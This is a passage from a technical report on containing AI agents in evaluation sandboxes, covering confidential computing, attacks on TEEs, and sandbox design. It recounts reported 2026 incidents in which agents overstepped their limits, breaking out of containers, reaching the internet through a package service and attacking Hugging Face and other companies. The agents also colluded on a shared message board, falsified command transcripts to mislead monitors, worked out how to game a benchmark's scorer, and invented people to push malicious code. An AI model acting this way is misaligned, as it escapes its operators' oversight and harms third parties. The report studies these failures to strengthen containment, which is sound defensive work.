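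An agent that has taken over a host is in much the same position as a dishonest machine owner. If the server program that answers the agent's requests runs in a separate confidential VM, the agent can't simply read the model's weights from memory. The operator must also encrypt the weights on disk and keep the key somewhere the agent can't reach. The agent could still send the server as many requests as its access allows.

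The operator can also protect a monitor that examines the agent's actions by running it in its own confidential VM. An agent on the host could not read the monitor's instructions or change its conclusions, but it could still stop the monitor or block its messages. The operator should therefore pause the agent automatically whenever the monitor's messages stop.

Attestation could also help an outside party, such as a regulator, check which sandbox an evaluation used. A signed report can show that a particular virtual machine image started with particular settings. It doesn't cover a network filter running elsewhere on the host, unless the filter also runs in a confidential VM and produces its own report. Since the outward test depends mostly on that filter, a report on the sandbox alone would leave out much of what the regulator needs to know.

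### What the operator can no longer see

Some security tools look for attacks by reading a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, where a program inside the virtual machine can't easily interfere. Confidential computing blocks these tools along with malicious hosts. NVIDIA's confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could leak information about a tenant's work, but those counters might have helped a provider notice an agent's unusual GPU use.

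In its design for customers' machines, NVIDIA specifies that nobody can log in to the virtual machine or open a command line in it, and that security logs record attestation events but none of the data passing through. These restrictions protect the model's owner from the customer, but if the workload is an agent, they also prevent customers from investigating what the agent is doing on their own premises.

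Shutting down a suspicious agent in a confidential VM can destroy evidence. The hardware deletes the encryption keys when the VM ends, so investigators can't recover the contents of its memory and have only what the system recorded elsewhere.

How much a confidential VM hides from the operator depends on where the harness runs. If it runs outside the sandbox, as in AISI's Inspect, the operator can record every command the model sends and every result it gets back, but mainly cannot see what the agent's programs do between a command and its result. If the harness runs inside the confidential VM, the host may see only encrypted traffic.

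An operator can build monitoring into the virtual machine, but an agent with root there could switch it off or feed it false information. Sending records to a separate machine as they are made, and running the monitor there, is safer. If the operator owns the host and trusts the people who run it, an ordinary microVM is usually better for running the agent because it is easier to inspect.

### Attacks on confidential computing

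Nearly all published attacks on confidential computing assume that the attacker controls the host, has physical access to the hardware, or both. An agent confined in a virtual machine has neither. If it escapes to the host, it could try the attacks that run in software, but it would still need a human accomplice for the physical ones. The table lists the main attacks from 2025 and 2026. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

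| Attack | Target | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Forged attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Physical access and control of the host's kernel | Stolen keys and forged attestation reports |
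| CVE-2024-56161 (2025) | AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator control of the host | Malicious code in the processor's microcode |
| Memory-access tracing (2026) | Intel TDX | Control of the host | Recovered users' prompts |
| Study of NVIDIA's confidential mode (2025) | H100 | Control of the host | Leaked details about commands and transfers |

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers disclosed in October 2025, does the most damage to attestation. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. The parts cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). With Intel's and AMD's encryption, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the researchers worked out secret keys by comparing recordings. These included keys that sign attestation reports, which they extracted from fully updated machines.

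TEE.fail used stolen processor keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection. It didn't have to break into the GPU, because the GPU's protection depends on a processor that the customer can trust. Two months earlier, NVIDIA's white paper had listed among its goals preventing devices attached to the PCIe or memory connections from leaking data.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works with DDR5 and so affects the latest processors. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. Operators therefore have to rely on locks, guards and trustworthy staff.

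Software attacks are more relevant to an escaped agent. CVE-2024-56161 was a weakness in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Google discovered that someone with administrator control of the host could load malicious microcode and so undermine SEV-SNP. AMD fixed it with microcode and firmware updates. The security blog Unmitigated Risk traces such attacks back to CacheWarp in 2023, which it describes as the first to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection from software.

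Encryption also doesn't hide which parts of memory a program uses. In May 2026, researchers presented an attack on TDX in which the host records memory accesses while a language model's software splits a prompt into tokens. A single recording was enough to reveal the prompt. The researchers suggested scrambling the access pattern as a short-term remedy but thought Intel would have to improve TDX itself. An agent that escaped to the host might use a similar method to read a monitor's prompts, although nobody seems to have tested whether a model could do it.

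Gu, Valdez and colleagues examined how data moves between a confidential VM and an H100. NVIDIA's driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but left much of the accompanying metadata readable. A malicious host could follow the progress of commands and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them. The timing of larger transfers also revealed something about their size. These leaks expose far less than a stolen key would. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary CUDA programs use, because its software is closed-source.

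### Can confidential VMs share a GPU through MIG?

When Gu and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*, NVIDIA hadn't released the driver for combining MIG with confidential computing, and its documents show that the combination was still unsupported well into 2026. An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) lists MIG and MPS among the features that confidential mode doesn't support. NVIDIA's design for customers' machines, last updated in June 2026, rules out both MIG and virtual GPUs.

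In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer reported being unable to turn MIG on while the GPU was in confidential mode. The reply was that the combination "is not currently supported". An NVIDIA product page nevertheless advertises Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with up to seven MIG partitions, each isolated "with confidential computing", and the customer had believed a similar claim. Another customer pointed out in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* that NVIDIA's newer white paper had dropped the example of several tenants sharing one GPU.

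An operator must choose between MIG and confidential computing, unless NVIDIA has released support for using them together since June without updating these documents. With confidential computing, each tenant gets at least one whole GPU, which closes the covert channels between MIG partitions but costs more. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container design say that every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode, so an operator can't use a few for confidential work and divide the rest with MIG.

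### Are the guarantees oversold?

People who propose confidential computing for AI security mostly want to prevent theft of model weights. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 argues that the need is growing because leading AI companies now spread their models across several cloud providers and kinds of chip. Weights are only as safe as the least secure place they run. According to the article, Google's own AI chips don't yet support confidential computing.

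Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, blames companies "big and small" for making exaggerated promises about confidential computing. The companies assure customers that their data stays safe even if an attacker controls the host's kernel, but the protection may fail if the attacker can also open the server. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers advised networks that rely on attestation not to let just anyone join with their own machine.

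How much protection confidential computing adds depends on who owns the machine. In a large cloud provider's guarded building, a physical attack would probably need an insider, so confidential computing is a worthwhile extra barrier between an escaped agent and a model's weights. It is much weaker on a customer's premises, where the person with the most reason to copy the weights may also have access to the server room. The same problem arises when an AI company wants to prove to a regulator which sandbox it used. The company owns the hardware and could in principle forge the hardware's report of which sandbox ran, so the regulator would need to inspect the machines or have someone independent run them.

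## What failed when agents got out of their sandboxes?

AI agents that have escaped from real test environments, rather than from benchmarks built to be escaped, have mostly done so over the network. None of the incidents described below is known to have involved an attack on a GPU, a processor or a hypervisor. In some cases the agent found a way around a boundary that was working as designed, and in others the boundary that the operators thought they had was not in place.

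In a minor early case in 2024, OpenAI told its model o1 to attack a program in another container, but that container had failed to start. The model searched the local network and found that someone had left Docker's control interface open to it. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target and read the answer. The weak point was a service the model could reach without breaking out of its own container.

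### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exploitation tasks. Their commands ran in containers inside virtual machines, and separate network controls blocked direct connections to the internet.

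The agents still needed to install software. OpenAI ran Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its research network so that the agents could do this without contacting public download sites themselves. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. It was therefore connected to both the research network and the internet, and OpenAI had to trust it to fetch only what it should.

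Agents had begun misusing Artifactory two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note there asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. In Lampson's terms, the notes were a storage channel. The agents didn't need to exploit a software flaw to leave them, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login with write access to Artifactory.

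By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make it contact internet sites for them. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents used another flaw to become administrators of the service.

The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents continued until 4 July, when their traffic took Artifactory down.

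OpenAI then found that the agents had taken over the service. It removed the shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and brought a rebuilt copy online early on 6 July. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent first got through the rebuilt service to the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the service went online.

### Two escapes from containers

On 9 July an agent broke out of its container and gained root in the virtual machine the container ran in. A second agent independently did the same that night. OpenAI doesn't name the weakness they used. When the second agent tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out by exploiting Artifactory, as other agents had done the day before without root in any virtual machine.

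Stronger isolation might have kept both agents in their containers, but it wouldn't have closed the route to the internet, because that route started from a service every agent was allowed to use.

The second kind of escape took place on 19 July, from Artifactory's own container. Agents found a publicly known kernel flaw (CVE-2026-53362) on the host machine. They adapted an existing exploit to gain root access to the host and could then move to connected systems. The Linux project normally assigns a CVE only once a fix exists, so an update would probably have blocked this escape.

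On the same day, agents powered by a different unreleased model found secrets that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. They used these secrets to regain administrator access to the service, then took control of the cluster it ran on. Agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

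OpenAI's technical report describes no escape from a virtual machine through its hypervisor, either in its closing timeline, which runs from 20 April to 20 July, or elsewhere. The machine that agents took over on 19 July belonged to a managed cloud service, so it was probably a virtual machine too. A hypervisor escape could still have occurred, because the timeline covers only key events and omits even the two agents that gained root in their virtual machines on 9 July. The lack of a reported escape is also little evidence of how well the hypervisor would have resisted an attack, because agents with an easier way out had no need to attack it.

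### A thousand agents on one message board

Once online, agents found Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally made public. They used these logins and flaws in Hugging Face's servers to run code on 41 of its production workers. In under 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents launched much of the attack from a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The customer was running an application there that anyone could use without logging in, and an agent broke into it and became root in the container. This gave the agents a machine outside OpenAI's network controls. Modal says its own isolation held, and OpenAI describes no attempt to break it.

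OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

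Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started ever found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

Communication also made the agents more capable, because one agent's discovery became the starting point for hundreds of others. Agents about to run out of budget agreed to spoil their own tasks in experiments to help the others. No agent working alone could have learned from those experiments, because its run would have ended before it saw the result.

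The agents also interfered with the record of their actions. Some got out of their containers and replaced part of the software that carries out commands, so the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found false outputs of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations were visible in the transcripts.

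But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means that agents never altered a log after the harness had written it. Even a harness outside the sandbox can't verify that a compromised sandbox ran the command it received.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone there knew who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, more than 11 days after the first agent got online through the rebuilt service. That alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company.

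### When do agents start probing?

Agents were much more likely to look for a way out when they couldn't do their task. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. If both figures count individual tasks, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

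(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may just be difficult, but METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of all the tasks are impossible to solve using the flaw the agent is given. Perhaps this share is higher than 22% because agents can sometimes succeed through a different flaw.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the message board. The evidence that time mattered is weaker, because agents tend to spend longest on tasks they can't solve.

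METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string that proves success on any task. They didn't submit it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted the string and passed.

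Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser was running as root, used that to change the time directly, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run used to produce the model that led the attack, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

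In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack systems outside an ExploitGym task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and harness from its commercial products. Even an improvement that large might not be enough for a company running tens of thousands of agents. If the number of agents on the message board had fallen by the same factor, about 12 would still have been there, and a single agent found the first working Hugging Face logins.

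### An escape on request

A model had already broken through a restricted network connection in April 2026, but in that case someone had told it to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, describes a test of an earlier version. A simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge.

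The computer could contact only a few approved services, but the model built an exploit that gave it broad internet access. It emailed the researcher and then, without being asked, posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites.

The limit on outgoing connections failed. The model was running on a separate system, and the test didn't show that it could reach its own weights or Anthropic's internal services. Anthropic doesn't say what kind of flaw the model exploited, so the case is poor evidence about any particular sandbox technology.

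The system card also reports that earlier versions of the model, during ordinary work inside Anthropic, searched the memory of other programs on the same machine without being asked. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. If a sandbox lets an agent read other programs' memory, the agent can get their passwords without leaving the machine.

In a harder test from the same period, however, run by an outside partner, an early version of Mythos Preview found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Anthropic cautions that such results are a lower limit on the model's ability, since it was still improving when it ran out of tokens. Still, the result is consistent with the real incidents, in which agents rarely had to defeat the strongest part of a sandbox.

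### Tests with the internet left on

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in 141,006 of its own runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

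The six runs took place in an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude didn't have to break or bypass anything to get out.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target but found a real company with the same name on the internet. It broke into the company's system and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In each run, the model eventually identified the system as real but continued anyway.

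In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, expecting its fictional target to install it. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. It ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. Claude stole that company's credentials and used them to continue its attack.

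An unreleased research model caused the third incident. It could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. The review covered many evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had a working connection or a target that Claude couldn't reach. The rate could be far higher under the conditions of the six runs.

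Nobody noticed the three incidents as they happened. Anthropic found them in late July by reading old transcripts, and the earliest dated from April. The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions.

At first Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gave the models more of the blame. It said they may have explained away signs that their targets were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A wider review of evaluations in Anthropic's own sandboxes found that models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary.

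The same mistake at Irregular affected Meta. In August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and said that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and that it involved no sandbox escape (Shepparton News).

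Irregular's description of the sandbox is fair, but Meta's model still broke into a company. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta asking what the misconfiguration was, which isolation standards applied and exactly when Meta detected the activity. The two cases also show a risk in using outside testers, because one supplier's mistake exposed the public to models from two companies. Either company could have found the mistake by checking whether the machines were online.

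### Internet access by design

AISI, the UK government's testing body, had a different problem because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents could download tools, and they worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

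The institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve the code. The institute found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

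These rates are far higher than Anthropic's. The report attributes two actions to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs, or 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was one in 35, or 3%. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete without going beyond the task. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the task in some runs where it had everything it needed.

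It's unclear how far the agents understood that their targets were real. The institute was still analyzing that question when it published its report, and its findings so far were mixed.

No agent escaped its virtual machine, but AISI says that none tried, so this isn't evidence that the virtual machines are strong. One agent did communicate with others by leaving public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts it had set up. Running agents in separate virtual machines doesn't stop them from communicating if they can all write to the same website.

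The institute's general security monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone undetected for longer.

### Configuration errors or a wider boundary?

The table sorts the incidents by the layer that failed. OpenAI's has three rows because agents got past three separate boundaries.

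| Incident | Boundary | What happened to it | What held | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Access to Docker's controls | Left open by mistake | No wider escape reported | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Short list of permitted services | Broken, on request | Model weights and internal systems | The researcher, from the model's email |
| OpenAI, from 8 July 2026 | Block on internet access | Gone round through the package service | Block on direct connections | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
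| OpenAI, 9 July 2026 | Container inside a virtual machine | Broken | Block on direct connections; no hypervisor escape described | OpenAI, afterwards |
| OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | The package service's own container | Broken through a known kernel flaw | No hypervisor escape described | OpenAI's monitoring |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Block on internet access | Never there | Anthropic's internal systems, which were separate | Anthropic, from old transcripts |
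| Meta, 2026 | Block on internet access | Never there | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI, July 2026 | Virtual machine, with internet access allowed | Not attacked | Virtual machine | AISI's monitoring |

The table includes only incidents that somebody detected and disclosed. Anthropic's went unnoticed for up to three months, until another company's incident prompted a search. An agent that left its sandbox quietly and damaged nothing might never appear in the table.

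One explanation for these failures is that people made ordinary mistakes. Someone left a control interface open, a supplier left machines online, and OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same login and ran an outdated kernel. OpenAI staff also saw the message board in June and let the run continue. If so, sandboxes work when operators set them up properly, and the remedy is more careful checking. This explanation fully fits the o1, Anthropic and Meta cases, because testing the connection or the control interface before each run would have revealed the problem.

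It fits the OpenAI incident less well. The network controls worked as OpenAI had designed them and kept blocking direct connections, even from an agent with root in its virtual machine. Agents got out through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had intentionally made available. OpenAI describes at least four flaws that agents exploited in it between 26 June and 13 July. The flaws were previously unknown, so checking the settings would not have found them. One of them, CVE-2026-66384, let an agent replace a trusted container image in Artifactory's storage with its own, though OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran the replacement. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the patches.

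On another reading, any service an agent can reach becomes part of the boundary, whatever its purpose. JFrog designed Artifactory to distribute software, and customers normally trust the programs that use it. But OpenAI was relying on it to withstand thousands of persistent attackers. Lampson's rule already covered this case: a confined program may call only programs that are confined or trusted.

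OpenAI was partly at fault for exposing such a complicated service, because a simple store of pre-approved packages with no internet connection would have given agents much less to attack. To avoid that mistake, an operator has to judge a service by what a hostile agent could make it do, as well as by whether its settings are correct.

The first reading explains more of the incidents, but the second explains the most damaging one. The problem the second describes is also likely to last longer, because operators can correct individual mistakes fairly quickly. It grows with each service the agent can reach. If each service has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use to escape, and the flaws are independent, an agent that can reach five services has a 41% chance of escaping.

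## How should a sandbox for evaluating capable agents be built?

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017), written long before the incidents of 2026, recommended that sandboxes guard against information leaks, attacks from inside the container, and an AI that manipulates people into helping it. But when UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in 2025, it was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI paused some of their tests to prepare for agents that look for ways to escape.

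### How the published designs compare

Because UK AISI grades tools, host isolation and network access separately, evaluators can fit the sandbox to the test. A test of container escapes, for example, needs strong isolation from the host but no internet, while a test of web research needs the internet but may not need to run code. The toolkit supports Docker for simple tests, Kubernetes for larger ones, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines, for high-risk ones. Managers and technical leads choose case by case.

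METR runs its evaluations with software called Hawk, which offers two levels of protection. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that the standard level usually means an ordinary container, while the strict level uses gVisor or a microVM. The task's writer controls network access at the standard level, but at the strict level Hawk won't start a task that requests internet access unless the person launching the evaluation has allowed it. This guards against a forgotten setting in someone else's task opening the network, but only if the user chooses the strict level or the operator has made it the default.

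OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and across the whole cluster. An agent that gets past the sandbox controls is still restricted by the cluster controls. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

| Design | Isolation from the host | Network access | What else it adds |
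|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Containers, or virtual machines for high-risk tests | Graded separately for each test | Separate limits on the model's tools |
| METR, strict level | gVisor or a microVM | None, unless the person launching the test opens it | Refuses to start if a control is missing |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Virtual machines for high-risk code | Two independent layers of control | Isolates, restricts or replaces shared services |
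| Anthropic, 2026 | "More robust isolation" for high-risk hacking tests | None by default, except to the model | A classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the run |

Official advice is similar. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice that is broader than the official hypervisor minimum Marchand and colleagues cite. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default and separating the agent's commands, the supporting services and the model from one another where possible.

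A hypervisor is only a minimum requirement. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attackable code to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even adding a display gives the agent more code to attack. Evaluators therefore have to strip the virtual machine down and assume that an agent may still escape.

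### A sandbox for a hacking test

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can break into a small, fictional company's network, and the model's developer has switched off the safety filters.

The model runs on its developer's servers, and the harness runs on a separate machine that the evaluator trusts. In METR's version, the harness makes every request to the model, using a temporary credential. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a sandbox that has neither a key to the model nor the address of the service that provides it. Anthropic lets its outside testers connect the test environment to the model, as long as they keep the keys elsewhere. Some harnesses need that connection, but in the Claude Cowork case, the user's files leaked through a very similar one. METR's arrangement is safer when the harness can stay outside the sandbox.

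The evaluator also has to switch off any tools that run on the developer's servers, such as web search. The sandbox's network rules don't affect these tools, so METR advises treating each one as giving the agent network access. If web search is left on, an agent in an otherwise sealed sandbox could still read the internet and might be able to send out short messages in its search terms.

The agent's commands run in a microVM that the evaluator creates for a single run and then destroys. Each of the fictional company's computers has its own microVM, on a network that connects only these machines. Agents in other runs can't reach them, which removes the obvious places for agents to leave notes for one another. The scoring program and the answers are on a machine with no network connection.

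The simplest way to supply software is to install it before the run. If the agent must be free to choose its own packages, the evaluator can provide a read-only, offline store of approved ones. METR also offers a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to named websites. The proxy normally allows downloads but not uploads, so an agent can copy code from GitHub but not publish any there. METR warns that the address of a request can still carry data out. In Lampson's terms, the proxy narrows a legitimate channel but doesn't close it. That may be good enough for a harmless coding task but not for this test.

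The instructions should specify which machines the agent may attack. Anthropic now recommends phrasing limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false, as it did at Irregular. But instructions can't replace technical limits. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

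Records of an agent's actions need to be kept out of its reach. A transcript from the harness isn't enough, since some of OpenAI's agents replaced the software that carried out their commands. METR's most restrictive microVMs come with a separate record of everything that crosses the virtual machine's boundary. The system shuts down any virtual machine that moves more than about 8 gigabytes in its lifetime. Like Lampson's limit on the rate of a leak, this cap protects model weights but not something as small as a password. Moving a terabyte of weights would take more than 100 virtual machines.

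A person or an automated monitor must also watch the run as it happens. Anthropic's classifier checks each proposed action for signs that the model is probing the sandbox or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If it finds any, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI uses monitors to check the model's reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a way to end a run automatically if nobody responds.

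OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it's easier to build a monitor that catches a known incident than the next one. Staff may also take an hour to respond to an alarm, while an agent can publish malicious software in minutes, so automatic blocking is the better choice for a hacking test, even if it spoils some harmless runs.

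Monitoring will still miss some attempts. Anthropic points out that any probabilistic defence has a "non-zero miss rate", and that people tire of approving an agent's actions one at a time. If each of 1,200 runs involved 100 commands, someone would have to approve 120,000 commands.

To stop a run, the evaluator should be able to cut the sandbox's network connection, pause the virtual machine from the host and disconnect the model. If the evaluator only disconnects the model, programs the agent has already started will keep running. Pausing the virtual machine before deleting it preserves its memory for investigators.

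### A sandbox for research on a GPU

Now suppose the agent's task is to make a small language model train faster. The model being evaluated still runs on its developer's servers, but the agent's experiments need a separate GPU.

None of METR's hardened sandboxes can pass a GPU through, so the strict level blocks GPU tasks unless the evaluator allows an exception. With an exception, the part of the task that uses the GPU runs in an ordinary container on the host's kernel. For untrusted code, METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of commands, or a dedicated machine.

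An evaluator who can afford it would do better to pass the whole GPU through to a full virtual machine on a host with no other tenants. This keeps NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel and closes the covert channels inside the GPU. The precautions against Rowhammer described earlier still apply.

Training data can be far larger than anything a hacking test needs, so the evaluator should copy the data, libraries and starting weights into the virtual machine before the run. The sandbox then needs no network. The harness exports the results in files of limited size. The evaluator should treat these files as untrusted, because opening a saved model in some formats can run code.

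Monitoring is harder than in the hacking test because the driver that reports the GPU's memory errors now runs inside the agent's virtual machine, where an agent with root could falsify the reports. The evaluator can read the error counts through the server's management hardware, if that hardware supports it, or check the GPU from a clean system after the run.

When a run ends, the host shuts down the virtual machine and resets the GPU. It then returns the GPU to a pool reserved for untrusted agents, because the firmware could still be altered after a reset. Stopping a run early can waste days of expensive training, so staff may hesitate when an alarm goes off. They will have less reason to hesitate if the harness regularly saves the agent's progress outside the sandbox.

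### The arithmetic of layers

If each run has a 0.1% chance of an escape from the sandbox to the internet, the earlier formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 independent runs at

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

If a second layer also fails in 0.1% of runs, independently of the first, the chance that both fail in the same run is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over 1,200 runs, the chance of at least one escape falls to about 0.12%, nearly 600 times lower than with one layer.

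This is why defence in depth is appealing, and why OpenAI now wants every security goal to have "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. But the second figure holds only if the layers are independent. If the agent finds a password that opens both layers, or if both rely on the same kernel, one success gets it through both. Suppose one in twenty of the ways through the first layer also defeats the second. The chance of an escape over 1,200 runs is then about 6%, roughly 50 times the figure for independent layers.

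If a network filter runs on the same host as the sandbox, an agent that takes over the host can probably switch the filter off. OpenAI's second set of network controls, in the wider cluster, should keep working after such a takeover. They might fail if an agent steals an administrator's login that works everywhere, and agents did find powerful credentials in July. Before adding a layer, an evaluator should therefore ask what single flaw or secret would defeat it along with the existing ones.

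Runs aren't independent either. The 0.1% might be the chance that the sandbox has a flaw that every agent would find. The chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs would then be only 0.1%, rather than 70%, but if the flaw exists, all 1,200 agents get out. The average number of escapes is 1.2 whether or not the runs are independent.

Communication between agents is worse than either, because it raises the average itself. Suppose the runs take place one after another, each agent has its own 0.1% chance of finding a way out, and every later agent learns the method from the first to succeed. The chance of at least one escape is still 70%, but the expected number of escapes rises from 1.2 to about 500:

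1,200 − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999¹²⁰⁰) ≈ 500.

Not all real agents would find the message or act on it, but the calculation suggests that keeping runs from communicating may be as valuable as adding another layer of isolation around each one. It also supports stopping every run at the first sign of an escape, not only the run that raised the alarm. AISI did this with all related evaluations in July.

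### What stronger isolation costs

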